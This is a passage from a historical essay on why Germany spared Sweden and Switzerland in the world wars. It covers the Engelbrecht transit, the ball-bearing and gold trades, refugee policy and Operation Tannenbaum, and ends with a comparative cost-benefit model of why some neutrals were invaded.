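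Gilmour finds no evidence that Germany planned to invade Sweden in 1940, and the main archive of German air force records contains no target planning for Sweden before 1943. Germany's threats still worked on the Swedes, who had just watched it take Denmark and southern Norway with almost no warning. Even Werner Dankwort, a senior German diplomat in Stockholm, later told interrogators that on three occasions he had believed Germany would act against Sweden, including during the dispute over transit that spring.

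### The crisis of June 1941

On 22 June 1941, the day it invaded the Soviet Union, Germany asked Sweden to let an armed division cross from Norway to Finland. Finland, which was about to join the attack, supported the request. The Engelbrecht Division, named after its commander, had 15,000 soldiers, according to *The Krylbo explosion*, a page by the Swedish railway museum (Järnvägsmuseet). Unlike the unarmed men on the leave trains, who were travelling to and from a garrison, these troops were going to the front with their weapons.

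The request split Hansson's coalition. Conservative and Agrarian ministers wanted to accept it, partly out of sympathy for Finland, and most Social Democrats wanted to refuse. Hansson told colleagues that the king might abdicate if the government said no. The Social Democrats in parliament first voted to refuse, but then decided, by 72 votes to 59, to give way if the other parties insisted, which kept the coalition together. On 25 June the government announced that it had granted passage to one division in a form that safeguarded Swedish sovereignty.

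Historians have argued over whether the king threatened to abdicate. Carlsson (2022) summarises the dispute in *Svenska Historia II*. In 1959 S. Plobeck argued that the threat was real, contradicting two members of the wartime cabinet. Two other historians challenged him in 1963. Plobeck also thought the cabinet would have reached the same decision without the king. That seems likely, because refusing would probably have broken up the coalition during the crisis.

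Sweden called up 130,000 conscripts in March 1941 but did not mobilise its army in June. Gilmour explains the decision not to mobilise as a way of assuring Germany that Sweden would comply. He has found no German plan to attack if Sweden refused, and calls the threat another bluff.

The government called the passage a single exception and refused Germany's request that summer to send a second division. It turned down further requests for transit and equipment late in the year. In December the Swedish commander-in-chief noted that Germany had not yet mentioned reprisals.

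Even so, Sweden had by then done Germany many favours. Before trade talks that month, Swedish officials drew up a list of thirteen for the Germans. Besides the trains, it included courier flights across Swedish territory, naval escorts for German ships in Swedish waters, depots of food and fuel in the north, and tents, stoves and trucks for the German army. From the autumn Sweden also let Germany buy on credit, up to a limit of about 200 million kronor, roughly a fifth of a year's trade. Germany later repaid what it had used.

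These favours to Germany carried some risk from the Allies. In July 1941 wagons loaded for the German military exploded at Krylbo, a railway junction north-west of Stockholm. Gilmour blames British sabotage, while Järnvägsmuseet says nobody ever proved it.

### Ball bearings for both sides

Ball bearings reduce friction between moving parts, and aircraft, tanks and submarines could not run without them. SKF, based in Gothenburg, made the best in Europe and had subsidiaries at Schweinfurt in Germany and Luton in England. Golson (2012), in *Did Swedish ball bearings keep the Second World War going?*, calculates that SKF and its subsidiaries supplied about 58 per cent of Germany's ball bearings and 31 per cent of Britain's.

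Most of those bearings were not exported from Sweden. Golson reports in the working-paper version of the article that direct exports from Sweden made up about 10 per cent of German supply and 15 per cent of British supply. The Swedish government could have stopped these exports, but it could control a factory in Schweinfurt only by withholding the machines and special steel that the factory bought from Sweden.

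In his thesis, Golson describes British shortages of very small and very large bearings, which American factories could not make up. At various times, hundreds of British tanks and as much as 10 per cent of aircraft production were waiting for Swedish bearings. Britain also paid less for them than Germany did, with a price in 1942 that was 68 per cent of the German one.

Shipments to Britain had to get past the German blockade. In January 1941 five Norwegian ships left Swedish waters and reached Britain with 18,800 tons of iron, steel, bearings and machine tools, worth 21 million kronor. In a second attempt, in the spring of 1942, only about 4,800 of some 24,500 tons got through. From October 1943 Britain used converted motor gunboats. Golson estimates that they carried 24,000 to 26,000 tons, inferring this partly from their capacity, but boats of that size could not have carried so much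 in a handful of voyages. The usual figure is about 350 tons. His totals for smuggling by sea in 1943 and 1944 are therefore much too high.

His figures for air freight are more reliable, because they come from Swedish records of each flight. Aircraft carried 46 tons of goods from Sweden to Britain in 1942, 209 in 1943 and 448 in 1944. The Swedish government knew about this traffic and did not ask for Germany's consent. Yet it had agreed with Britain in December 1939 to keep exports to Germany at or below their 1938 value. So Britain had a say in Sweden's trade with Germany, while Germany did not control some of the most valuable Swedish exports to Britain.

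Money also reached Britain. In the VoxEU column, Golson puts capital transfers between Sweden and Britain at an average of 0.8 per cent of GDP a year, presumably Sweden's GDP. In most of the relationships he studied, between other neutrals and belligerents, the figure was 0.1 to 0.5 per cent.

Sweden nevertheless exported far more to Germany's side than to Britain's. In 1941 it sold goods worth 1,151 million kronor to German-controlled Europe and 49 million to the Allies. The bearings mattered to Britain because they were scarce, and a few tons could allow many aircraft to be finished.

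Golson's thesis is inconsistent about the effect of an embargo. He writes in one place that cutting off the bearings would probably have altered the course of the war, and in another that it would only have slowed either side down. The second claim fits his evidence better, since most of Germany's bearings came from factories inside Germany. He agrees with the economic historian Alan Milward, who argued in 1967 that Sweden could not have stopped the war by withholding ore.

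### Moving towards the Allies

Sweden began to change its policy around the time of the German defeat at Stalingrad. In early 1943 it released two Norwegian ships in Gothenburg that the Allies wanted, although its foreign minister, Christian Günther, had promised Germany never to do so. In March Hitler complained that the Swedes obstructed him whenever they could, and said they obviously knew "that I can do nothing to them".

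At the end of July, days after Mussolini fell, Sweden told Germany that the leave trains must stop, and they stopped in August. The government had strengthened its forces in case Germany retaliated. It had 367,000 conscripts under arms in July, and the army was far better than in 1940, though the air force was still weak. Hansson did not want to seem to yield to Allied pressure, because he thought this might encourage the Soviet Union to make its own demands.

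In 1943 Germany asked General von Schell, who commanded a tank division in Norway, to plan an attack on Sweden in case the Allies landed in Scandinavia and Sweden failed to resist them. He proposed a rapid thrust through central Sweden. But from August the army sent the reserves he needed to Denmark, France and Russia. By December his superior in Norway had concluded that an invasion with two divisions in reserve would certainly bog down.

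Trade changed more slowly than transit. In September 1943 Sweden agreed with Britain and the United States to reduce its exports to Germany, and for 1944 it cut ore exports from 10 million to 7 million tons. The cut spared the low-phosphorus grades that German arms makers needed most. In April 1944 the Allies paid SKF 22 million kronor to restrict its bearing exports for six months. Fritz shows that ball-bearing deliveries fell from 6,129 tons in 1943 to 1,016 tons in 1944, while deliveries of bearing steel rose from 12,520 to 20,820 tons. Sweden also sent more machinery for making bearings. According to Fritz, the Allies did not know that Sweden was compensating Germany in this way. Exports to Germany stopped in the autumn of 1944. When the chief German negotiator complained, Günther replied that Swedish policy had always put Sweden's own interests first.

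Sweden's help to its neighbours grew over the same period. Before the war and in its first years, Sweden had turned away many Jewish refugees. In October 1943, when Germany moved to deport the Danish Jews, Sweden offered to take them all, and more than 7,000 escaped across the strait. Sweden trained Norwegian and Danish refugees as "police troops", who were really light infantry, and let weapons through to the Danish resistance. It also gave Britain the wreckage of a German rocket that had crashed in Sweden, and allowed a radio station in Malmö that helped British aircraft navigate.

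In 1944 and 1945 Sweden gave the Allies help that was harder to deny than its earlier favours. Allied and Norwegian teams watched and sabotaged German forces from four secret bases on the Swedish side of the Norwegian border. American aircraft flew Norwegian troops from Swedish airfields. On 30 April 1945 Britain and the United States asked for staff talks on sending an army through Sweden to free Norway, and Sweden agreed to them the same day. The German garrison in Norway surrendered on 8 May, before the talks led to any action.

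### Whether Sweden conceded more than it had to

For decades most Swedes accepted what the historian Johan Östling calls "small-state realism", the view that a small country in a dangerous place had done what it could. Franssen describes how younger historians attacked this view in the 1990s, arguing that the concessions were immoral and had helped to prolong the war and the Holocaust. The argument continues in two Swedish books published in 2024, one called *Bad Conscience* in translation and the other tracing "Swedish footprints on the road to the Holocaust". In a recent review of both, Bergquist describes the year from June 1940 as surely the most dramatic in recent centuries of Swedish history.

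Gilmour defends the government by considering what it could know and the harm a mistake would have done. Hitler was secretive and unpredictable, and had attacked countries against the advice of his own generals. Sweden also faced danger from other countries. Britain and France had planned to march into the ore fields, Soviet submarines sank Swedish ore ships, and Soviet aircraft bombed the Stockholm area in February 1944. Gilmour also argues that an elected government owed its first duty to its own citizens. Östling, who is more critical of Sweden's early refugee policy and wartime censorship, adds that an occupied Sweden could not have sheltered anyone from Denmark or Norway.

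Critics reply that the German threat faded long before Sweden ended its concessions. The historian Paul Levine, whom Gilmour quotes to rebut, held that the threat, especially after 1943, was "ultimately more apparent than real". Klas Åmark argues that Sweden could then have done more for the Allies and for the victims of Nazism. Some of Gilmour's own evidence supports the critics. Germany threatened Sweden in 1940 and 1941 without a plan to invade, and it did not retaliate when Sweden refused its later requests. By the end of 1943, German commanders in Norway lacked the troops to invade.

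Most of this was hidden from the Swedish cabinet, so it is weak grounds for criticizing the decision of June 1940. Sweden was isolated, its army was badly equipped, and Germany had just overrun five neutral countries in ten weeks. The Engelbrecht decision is more questionable. Germany was committing most of its army to the invasion of the Soviet Union that week and is unlikely to have wanted another campaign. But few people in Stockholm expected the Soviet Union to hold out for long, and a victorious Germany would have held a refusal against Sweden.

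Sweden's extra deliveries of steel and machinery to Germany in 1944 are the hardest to excuse. By then Sweden had ended the leave trains without being punished by Germany, and it was hiding the deliveries from the Allies, who it expected would win. According to Fritz, the Allies could not replace German coal, and Sweden wanted to keep as much of the trade as possible to avoid disrupting its own industry. Protecting industry was a real interest, but a much weaker reason for arming Germany than the fear of invasion had been in 1940.

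## Switzerland: neutral through both wars, for disputed reasons

Switzerland, like Sweden, escaped invasion in both wars. In the second, it was almost surrounded by Germany, Italy and German-held territory. The Swiss long credited their army, while critics pointed to the services Swiss factories and banks provided to Germany. Others think Germany had more urgent things to do.

### A divided country in 1914

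The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, called up about 220,000 soldiers within a week of the outbreak of war, according to the Swiss Federal Archives' *Armed neutrality and active service in Switzerland*. They were poorly equipped, and Tanner (2019) judges in *Switzerland* that they could not have defended the country that summer. The government had grain for sixty days and expected the war to last six months at most.

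On 3 August 1914 parliament gave the Federal Council almost unlimited powers and elected Ulrich Wille as general, a post that Switzerland fills only in an emergency. Wille openly sympathised with Germany. Most German speakers also favoured Germany, but most French speakers favoured France, and his election offended them (Moos 2017, *Domestic Politics and Neutrality (Switzerland)*). French speakers were also angry that the government had not protested at the invasion of Belgium (Swissinfo, *War widens cultural divide in Switzerland*).

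The split worried the government because France or Germany might hold the Swiss state responsible for what its citizens said. In December 1914 the writer Carl Spitteler told an audience in Zurich that the Swiss across the language border were their brothers, while the Germans were only neighbours, and that even the best neighbour could "fire at us with his guns".

Wille's support for neutrality was conditional. In July 1915 he wrote to the foreign minister, Arthur Hoffmann, that if Switzerland had to enter the war to keep its independence, the moment was favourable. He had the Central Powers in mind as allies. The general staff had already made military arrangements with Germany and Austria-Hungary, because it thought France was the most likely attacker.

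Dodis, the online edition of Swiss diplomatic documents, ranks the fears of the first year differently, with the army command most worried about Italian nationalists, who wanted to bring all Italian speakers into Italy. As the front in France settled into trenches, the Swiss also feared that one side would try to go around it through Switzerland. French planners prepared such a march, known as Plan H, but dropped it when Germany attacked at Verdun in February 1916. Germany had less reason to invade, since its main attack had gone through Belgium and a neutral Switzerland protected the southern end of its front.

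### Imports under foreign supervision

Switzerland imported about half its food and had no coast, so every overseas cargo had to cross a belligerent's territory. Both sides used this dependence as leverage and began blacklisting Swiss companies late in 1914. In 1915 the Allies insisted that a state monopoly handle all grain imports. That November a new Swiss company, the Société Suisse de Surveillance économique (SSS), began supervising imports on the model of the Dutch trade trust. Germany had set up its own agency in Zurich that summer.

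Hoffmann said Switzerland could starve, fight or submit, and the government submitted. The public joked that the initials SSS stood for the French for "Swiss sovereignty suspended".

Many companies profited from the war. Between 1915 and 1920 the authorities recorded 2.4 billion francs of taxable war profits, which Tanner compares to the purchasing power employees lost over the same period. By the end of the war a sixth of the population relied on emergency support. A national strike broke out in November 1918, and the government put about 110,000 soldiers and border guards on duty. The Allies had told the Swiss envoy in Rome that they were ready to intervene if there was a revolution, so the Federal Council protested in advance against any interference.

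### The colonels and the peace telegram

Two scandals gave the Allies reason to doubt Swiss neutrality. From December 1914 two colonels on the general staff, Karl Egli and Moritz von Wattenwyl, secretly gave Germany Russian diplomatic dispatches that the Swiss had decoded. From February 1915, according to 1914-1918-Online, they also passed confidential army bulletins to the German and Austro-Hungarian representatives in Bern. Swiss officers could still visit the fronts and identify units, which Austria-Hungary could not do in Italy. *The First World War and the End of the Habsburg Monarchy* calls Egli's information on Italian forces "of inestimable value".

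André Langie, a French-speaking cryptographer, decoded the dispatches and worked out where they were going. He told the Federal Council in December 1915. In a letter in Dodis (1981), an official who answered the charge wanted first to establish what sort of person Langie was. Wille quietly moved the colonels to other posts and called their conduct "gruff tactlessness". Newspapers broke the story in January 1916, and under public pressure the government forced a trial.

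The colonels told the military court that they had needed to give the Central Powers something in exchange for intelligence. The court acquitted them, but Wille then gave each twenty days' arrest, and the Federal Council dismissed them from the army. Their defence had some merit, because a small army must often trade for information. But they had traded with only one side, and the trial largely left out the more serious matter of the Russian dispatches.

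The affair weakened the army's pro-German leadership. Switzerland had already discussed military cooperation with the Central Powers against the Entente, and in June 1916 Swiss officers began secret talks with France about fighting together if Germany invaded.

The second scandal involved Hoffmann himself. In May 1917 Robert Grimm, a socialist member of parliament, travelled to Petrograd and looked into the chances of peace between Russia and Germany. Hoffmann cabled him German peace terms in the official Swiss cipher. The Russians deciphered the message and expelled Grimm, and Hoffmann resigned in June.

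A separate peace would have freed German armies to fight in the west, so the Allies saw the telegram as help for Germany. The Spectator, a British weekly, wrote at the time that Hoffmann had acted "in the German interest". Moos finds this too simple and thinks Hoffmann hoped for a wider peace, though even then the proposal would have helped Germany first.

Hoffmann's successor, Gustave Ador, was a French speaker and president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, and the Allies trusted him more. They still attached reservations to their recognition of Swiss neutrality later in the war, because they feared that Germany might march through the country.

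After the First World War, Switzerland joined the League of Nations on the understanding that it would take part in economic sanctions but not military ones. In 1938 it stopped taking part in economic sanctions too and returned to full neutrality.

### Encirclement and the Alpine redoubt

In 1939 the Swiss parliament elected Henri Guisan, a French speaker, as general. His army had no operational plans, too little heavy artillery, and hardly any tanks or military aircraft, according to *Switzerland, National Socialism and the Second World War* (2002). The report is by the Independent Commission of Experts Switzerland – Second World War, usually known as the Bergier Commission after its chairman, the historian Jean-François Bergier. Parliament created the commission in December 1996, after accusations from abroad about wartime gold and dormant bank accounts.

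To make up for these weaknesses, the Swiss and French armies had secretly agreed to work together if Germany attacked Switzerland. That agreement became worthless in June 1940, when France collapsed, Italy entered the war, and German tanks reached the western Swiss border. Only a stretch of frontier with unoccupied France, near Geneva, remained outside direct Axis control, until German and Italian troops closed that gap in November 1942.

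Guisan responded with a plan to fight on from the redoubt, a fortified area in the Alps. He announced it to his senior officers on 25 July 1940 on the Rütli, the meadow where, according to legend, the Swiss Confederation began. Light forces would delay an invader on the lower ground to the north, while the main army held the mountains and the passes. The plan abandoned Zurich, Basel, Bern and Geneva to occupation, along with most of the country's industry and population, including the soldiers' families.

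Switzerland's military plan was to deny Germany the Alpine railway tunnels that linked it to Italy. Germany could take the cities, but Swiss troops would blow up the tunnels and hold the ground above them. The threat was weaker than it looked, because railway companies and other interests resisted the preparations, and engineers had only partly fitted the tunnels with explosives by the summer of 1942. According to the Bergier Commission, the Germans seem to have believed that the charges had been in place since 1940.

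The army also shrank as it moved into the mountains, from about 450,000 men on duty in July 1940 to 150,000 by October, because the government wanted men back at work. Morale was poor. An army report of 13 August found that three-quarters of the troops no longer believed they would get an order to fight. The Swiss colonel Eugen Bircher thought a single German tank regiment could have reached Bern.

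### Operation Tannenbaum

German officers were studying an invasion of Switzerland that summer, under plans later known as Operation Tannenbaum ("fir tree"). Swissinfo's *Fall of France saved Switzerland from Nazi invasion*, which reports the work of the German historian Stefan Schäfer, dates Hitler's request for plans to a few days before the French armistice of 22 June 1940. The blog post *Operation Tannenbaum, Part II* (Automatic Ballpoint, 2010) describes a first draft of 26 June by Captain Otto Wilhelm von Menges of the army high command. The draft assigned the attack to the 12th Army, part of an army group under Wilhelm von Leeb, who inspected the border himself. Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, later recalled "outbursts of Hitler's fury against Switzerland" that he thought might lead to action at any minute.

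The planners kept changing the routes, and estimates of the force differ. Everything Everywhere's *Operation Tannenbaum*, a popular account, gives 11 German and 15 Italian divisions with up to 500,000 men. War History Online's *To This Day, The Myth Still Abounds* gives 300,000 to 500,000. Germany would have annexed the German-speaking areas, while Italy and Vichy France would have taken the Italian- and French-speaking ones.

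The high command approved a plan in October 1940, and Schäfer believes the attack was due at the start of 1941. Hitler never ordered it. He had been turning his attention east since September, and on 18 December he ordered preparations for the invasion of the Soviet Union. By then the army had set Tannenbaum aside.

Schäfer gives the armistice as a main reason Switzerland escaped invasion. He argues that if France had fought on, Germany would have sent troops through Switzerland to reach southern France and the Mediterranean quickly. This explains June 1940 well, but it cannot be the whole answer, because German officers kept planning an invasion for months afterwards.

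The Bergier Commission found that the Swiss were most afraid of a German attack in May 1940 and March 1943, when there was little danger of one. In the summer of 1940, while Menges and others were planning an invasion, the Swiss were surprisingly calm about that threat and worried more about living under German supremacy.

### Arms, credit, gold and trains

After the fall of France the Swiss government encouraged exports to Germany, partly to prevent unemployment and partly to obtain coal. The commission's figures for arms, ammunition and fuses, in millions of francs, show how fast the trade changed direction:

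| Year | Germany | Italy | Britain and France |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 34.6 | 34.7 | 61.2 |
| 1941 | 153.8 | 62.0 | 0.6 |
| 1942 | 174.4 | 35.8 | 4.1 |
| 1943 | 200.3 | 15.6 | 0.4 |
| 1944 | 43.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Germany took about 62 per cent of the 980 million francs' worth of weapons that Switzerland exported in those five years. They made up only about 1 per cent of Germany's finished armaments, but the Swiss share was higher for certain parts and probably exceeded 10 per cent for time fuses. The commission thinks Switzerland helped German rearmament more in the 1920s and early 1930s, when it let German firms develop weapons on Swiss soil that the Treaty of Versailles banned in Germany.

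Germany bought much of this on Swiss credit. The two countries settled their trade through a clearing system, in which each country's importers paid into a domestic account and its exporters drew their money from it. When Germany bought more than its payments covered, the Swiss state advanced the difference to Swiss exporters. Two agreements, in August 1940 and July 1941, allowed these advances. The 1941 credit was 850 million francs, a figure the government kept from the public. By the end of the war, the advances to the Axis had reached 1,121 million francs.

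The commission calls this credit a breach of neutrality because it favoured one side. Jean Hotz, who ran the government's trade division, defended it by saying that without the 1941 agreement, Switzerland would have had to spend about another billion francs a year on mobilisation. Germany also let some Swiss goods cross its territory on the way to Britain and the United States. When a member of parliament warned that later generations would judge the policy, the economics minister, Walther Stampfli, replied, "I am not interested in what our descendants will say." He said he cared more about what people would say if they had no coal or food.

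Swiss purchases of gold mattered more to Germany than Swiss arms did. The Swiss National Bank bought gold worth 1,231 million francs from the Reichsbank, the German central bank, and Swiss commercial banks bought another 101 million. Almost four-fifths of the Reichsbank's gold shipments abroad went through Switzerland. Germany needed francs because other countries would accept them but not marks. It used them to buy tungsten from Spain and Portugal and oil from Romania, whose central banks could then exchange the francs for gold in Switzerland. The Reichsbank's vice-president called these dealings "of vital importance to the war".

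Germany had stolen much of the gold, including coins from the Belgian central bank. According to JTA, a Jewish news agency, the commission found that more than 260 pounds came from concentration camp victims, and that the Swiss bank made no effort to avoid such gold. A 1997 American government study found no evidence that Swiss authorities knew at the time that they were receiving the victims' gold, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Swiss Served as Bankers for Nazis, U.S. Report Says*. The Reichsbank had melted it down and mixed it with other gold.

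The National Bank's defenders argue that it bought gold to keep the currency stable. But the commission rejects the idea that the German purchases held down inflation, since a central bank puts more money into circulation when it buys gold. The bank bought far more gold from the United States and Britain, about 2,900 million francs' worth, but those countries had acquired theirs lawfully. The Allies had been warning the bank about the German gold since 1943. On 8 March 1945 Switzerland promised them that it would stop nearly all purchases, but a month later it made a new agreement with the Reichsbank and took more gold.

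Every day up to thirty goods trains passed through the Gotthard tunnel and about twelve through the Simplon. Most of the southbound traffic was German coal. Between 1941 and 1944, roughly half or more of Italy's coal imports crossed Switzerland. The Swiss government never treated coal as war material, but it let no German troops through. The commission found no proof of the persistent rumour that Germany hid weapons under the coal, but the Swiss searched the trains systematically only once, in July 1941.

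From the autumn of 1943, Germany sent plundered Italian machinery and raw materials north on the same lines. The Swiss decided to turn back used goods and let new ones through. The rule was crude, but it seems to have helped reduce the traffic by about a fifth that winter. Switzerland tightened the limits in March 1944 under Allied pressure and stopped the transit a year later.

### Refugees

In August 1942 Switzerland closed its border to people fleeing "solely for reasons of race". Its authorities already knew that Jews were in extreme danger. Swiss diplomats had reported deportations and mass killings since late 1941, and in May 1942 the consul in Cologne had sent photographs to army intelligence that showed suffocated Jews being unloaded from goods wagons.

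The Bergier Commission found that Swiss nutrition was good by wartime standards and that food shortages did not drive the policy of sending refugees back. It gives more weight to antisemitism and an older fear of too many foreigners settling in the country. Trade concessions gained Switzerland coal and perhaps safety, but it is hard to see what the country gained from its refugee policy.

Switzerland gave refuge to about 60,000 civilians fleeing Nazi persecution, slightly fewer than half of them Jews. The number it turned away is uncertain. Officials recorded 9,703 by name, and the commission treats about 10,000 as the minimum. Surviving statistics show another 14,500 refusals without names. Some people tried more than once, so the commission assumed that one in three was refused twice, which left roughly 10,000 more individuals. It concluded that Switzerland turned back or deported more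 than 20,000 people. In 1999 it had put the figure at about 24,500.

Swissinfo's *Probe lays bare Swiss wartime role* reports that the Nazi hunter Serge Klarsfeld puts the number of Jews refused entry below 5,000. The commission counted refugees of every kind, but its total still conflicts with his figure because the commission believes that a large proportion of those refused up to the spring of 1944 were Jewish. The register of refusals no longer exists, and the anonymous statistics do not give people's religion. An entry could also stand for a whole family, which would push the total up. The commission's total is therefore a reasonable estimate of all refusals but a poor guide to how many of those refused were Jews.

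### The Washington Agreement

The victors wanted the looted gold back, and they could put pressure on Switzerland. The United States had frozen Swiss assets in June 1941, including almost two-thirds of the National Bank's gold, and the Allies still had Swiss companies on their blacklists.

Under the Washington Agreement of 25 May 1946, Switzerland paid the Allies 250 million francs in gold, without admitting a legal duty to do so. It also promised to liquidate German property in Switzerland and give the Allies half the proceeds. In return, the Allies dropped their claims over the gold and ended the blacklists, and the United States released the frozen assets. In 1952 a single payment of 121.5 million francs replaced the promised share of the proceeds.

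The gold payment was worth about a fifth of the gold the National Bank had bought from the Reichsbank. The Allies probably accepted so little partly because they wanted Swiss help with Europe's recovery. In January 1945 Joseph Grew, a senior American diplomat, had advised against pressing Switzerland too hard, partly because it might help rebuild the European economy.

### Deterrence, usefulness or other priorities

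The case for deterrence is that Switzerland would have been hard to conquer. An invasion would have tied down many divisions in difficult country, and Germany might have lost the Alpine railways. But in October 1940 German planners expected the Swiss to surrender quickly. Even if they were wrong, this suggests that fear of a hard campaign was not deterring them. The redoubt also barely existed in the summer of 1940, when the danger was greatest, and two-thirds of the Swiss army was on its way home.

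The German records better support economic usefulness as the reason, at least for the later years. In early 1943 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the head of the high command, Wilhelm Keitel, wanted to withhold raw materials until Switzerland supplied more. Hitler also wanted to be tough, but he sided with more moderate ministries because he feared that in an open trade war Switzerland would find other suppliers through Italy. They do not seem to have been discussing invasion.

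Golson (2014), in *Swiss Trade with the Allies and the Axis Powers*, finds that Switzerland made concessions when it had to but was far from under German control. Germany sent Switzerland more goods than it received, and paid higher prices for Swiss goods.

The timing weakens the argument that Germany spared Switzerland for its economic services. Germany planned an invasion in the summer and autumn of 1940, when Switzerland had sold it few weapons and little gold. The largest credit came in July 1941, and the heaviest gold purchases began late that year. Hitler might have spared Switzerland for what he expected it to provide, and the August 1940 trade agreement is some evidence for this. But the armistice in France, the air war against Britain and the coming attack on the Soviet Union are a stronger explanation than services Switzerland had not yet performed, because they gave Germany better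 uses for its army.

Germany's other priorities therefore best explain why it did not invade Switzerland in 1940, and Switzerland's usefulness best explains why Germany showed so little interest in invading later. The Swiss army probably had a small effect, because it meant an invasion would need many divisions and months of planning.

The German records show that officers drafted invasion plans, roughly when they did so, and that Hitler never ordered an attack. They are a less reliable guide to how much Germany needed Switzerland, because officials competing for supplies exaggerated. In December 1944 one department called a piece of Swiss rock crystal "essential to the war effort", though an official at the economics ministry had said in January that most Swiss imports were of no interest to Germany. The records also can't show how Swiss troops would have fought, or whether Hitler would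 have returned to the plans after beating the Soviet Union. Most Swiss at the time assumed that he would sooner or later make their country a vassal or divide it up.

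## Why some neutrals were spared and others invaded

Germany carried out all four invasions, and at one time or another it planned for war against each of the five countries. Its choice in each case came down to a comparison of gains and losses. An invader attacks when

M + D > C + T

- M is the military value of the territory: the routes, ports, airfields and resources that the invader can use only by holding the country.
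- D is the value of denial, or how much harm the enemy could do from the territory, weighted by the chance that it would get in if the invader stayed out.
- C is the cost of conquest and garrison. It includes losses in the attack, whatever the troops could have done elsewhere, and any new enemies the attack brings into the war.
- T is the trade and services that the neutral supplies and that an invasion would interrupt or destroy.

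A neutral that guards its borders well keeps D low, because the enemy is unlikely to get in. The invader also doesn't have to guard those borders itself. T excludes anything the invader could simply seize. When German troops took the Skoda arms works in Czechoslovakia in March 1939, they gained nearly 300 good tanks, according to Nickels, so the factory added to M. Swedish iron ore belonged in T, because Swedish troops could have wrecked the mines before an invader reached them.

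Golson models a similar comparison as a game between the invader and the neutral. The invader compares its net gain from war (roughly M + D − C) with the concessions on offer, and attacks if the gain is larger. The neutral will concede up to what it would lose in an invasion, but would prefer to concede only slightly more than the invader's net gain. Peace therefore holds while the concessions are worth more than the invader's net gain and less than the neutral's loss.

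A second belligerent makes it harder for a neutral to avoid invasion through concessions, since each side also resents what the neutral gives the other. If one side seems about to invade, the other has a reason to invade first, and further concessions lose their value. Golson compares this to a bank run and gives Norway in 1940 as an example. However, he defines the resentment inconsistently, first as how much the neutral's trade is worth to the enemy, which makes war more likely as it increases, and elsewhere as how much of that trade a belligerent will tolerate, which makes war less likely as it increases.

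### The ten cases scored

From Germany's point of view, when each country was most exposed, the terms looked roughly as follows. The scores are judgements, not measurements.

| Case | Military value (M) | Denial (D) | Conquest and garrison (C) | Trade lost (T) | Invaded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, first war | Very high | Low | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Netherlands, first war | Medium | Low | Medium | High | No |
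| Norway, first war | Low | Medium | High | Medium | No |
| Sweden, first war | Low | Low | High | High | No |
| Switzerland, first war | Low | Low | High | Medium | No |
| Belgium, second war | High | High | Low | Low | Yes |
| Netherlands, second war | High | High | Low | Low | Yes |
| Norway, second war | High | High | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Sweden, second war | Low | Medium | Medium | High | No |
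| Switzerland, second war | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | No |

Only military value separates the neutrals Germany invaded, which all score high or very high, from those it spared, which all score medium or lower. The difficulty of invading and the value of trade may have made the difference in a few cases, most plausibly the Netherlands in 1914, but neither protected a country whose territory Germany badly wanted.

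The pattern may look neater than it was, because anyone who fills in such a table already knows which countries were invaded. In October 1939 the German naval staff would probably have rated Norway as hard to take. A year later, the officers planning an invasion of Switzerland expected a quick surrender and would have rated it as easy to take.

### Three paired comparisons

Pairs of cases that share most of their features are better evidence than the scores. Belgium and the Netherlands faced the same German general staff in the same week of August 1914. Both were small and had been neutral for decades, and an early version of the German war plan sent troops through both. According to War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, this version would have suited the army better than the one it used. Moltke gave it up years before the war, accepting a military disadvantage to keep the Netherlands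 neutral. His decision is the best evidence in the ten cases that trade could protect a country.

The Netherlands' usefulness to German trade protected it because the German army could attack France without the railways of Dutch Limburg. Antwerp had also been a major outlet for German trade, but that did not save Belgium, because German planners saw no way to defeat France quickly without crossing the country.

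Germany spared the Netherlands in 1914 but overran it in 1940. Dutch policy was much the same both times, so it cannot explain the different outcomes. The difference was that by 1940 bombers had made Dutch territory more valuable to both sides, and the British blockade had made Dutch trade less valuable.

The Netherlands had also become easier to conquer. *'In the interest of peace and quiet in Europe'* (Klinkert, 2019), a study of Dutch strategy from 1890 to 1940, argues that armed neutrality suited the country until the First World War but that the country adapted badly afterwards. Since all four terms moved in the same direction, the comparison cannot show how much each one mattered. The history of the German plan suggests that air power mattered most, since the objection to taking only part of the country came from the air force.

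In April 1940, Germany invaded Norway but not Sweden, although the two neighbours had similar policies and Germany cared about both largely because of the same iron ore. The mines were in Sweden, and the ore's route to Germany ran through Norway. Norway had an Atlantic coast that the German navy wanted and the British navy could reach. Sweden had no such coast, and once Germany held Norway, the Allies could hardly get to Sweden.

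Sweden's concessions cannot explain why Germany invaded Norway and not Sweden, because the largest of them, the leave trains, came in the summer, after Germany had made its choice. Denmark's case supports the explanation based on location. Denmark had about 14,000 men under arms and threatened nobody, but Germany occupied it on the same day it invaded Norway. Wylie notes that the airfield at Aalborg, in northern Denmark, was enough justification for Germany.

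### Rival explanations

Belgium in 1914 is the worst fit for the explanation that legal guarantees protected neutrals. Its guarantee made invasion riskier by helping to bring Britain in, but Germany had decided to accept that risk. Kruizinga explains that before 1914 the great powers had valued neutrality because it kept wars small and trade open. Legal status lost much of its force once both sides claimed to be fighting to remake the world, because they no longer cared about stability for its own sake and each neutral had to be of some practical use to them.

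Belgium, which Germany invaded in 1940, is the hardest case for the idea that armed strength protected neutrals. Golson puts its forces at about 600,000 men, compared with 435,000 in Switzerland and 403,000 in Sweden, though the Swedish figure is from 1937. Belgium was the only one of the five with tanks, but it had ten to Germany's 4,700. Nickels doubts that Germany spared Switzerland because so many of its citizens were armed, since Yugoslavia posed a similar risk of partisan war and Germany invaded it anyway. But he thinks the publicly announced Alpine redoubt and the threat to destroy transport links may have helped delay an attack.

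Neutral states' armies did more to reassure belligerents than to frighten them. Klinkert (2017), in *Military and Strategy (The Netherlands)*, explains that the Dutch plan to fall back and hold the fortified west would make the country a credible ally if another power came to its aid. Belligerents were most likely to want Limburg and Zeeland, but the army could not station strong forces in either area without risking their destruction.

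The neutrals might have made themselves harder to invade by acting together. In the eighteenth century, neutrals had often formed leagues of armed neutrality, sometimes with a great power as patron. Wylie describes a weaker attempt in the 1930s by the Oslo group (the Nordic countries, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg). The group made some effort to coordinate defence planning, but its members disagreed about which large neighbour was the most dangerous, and no great power wanted to sponsor them.

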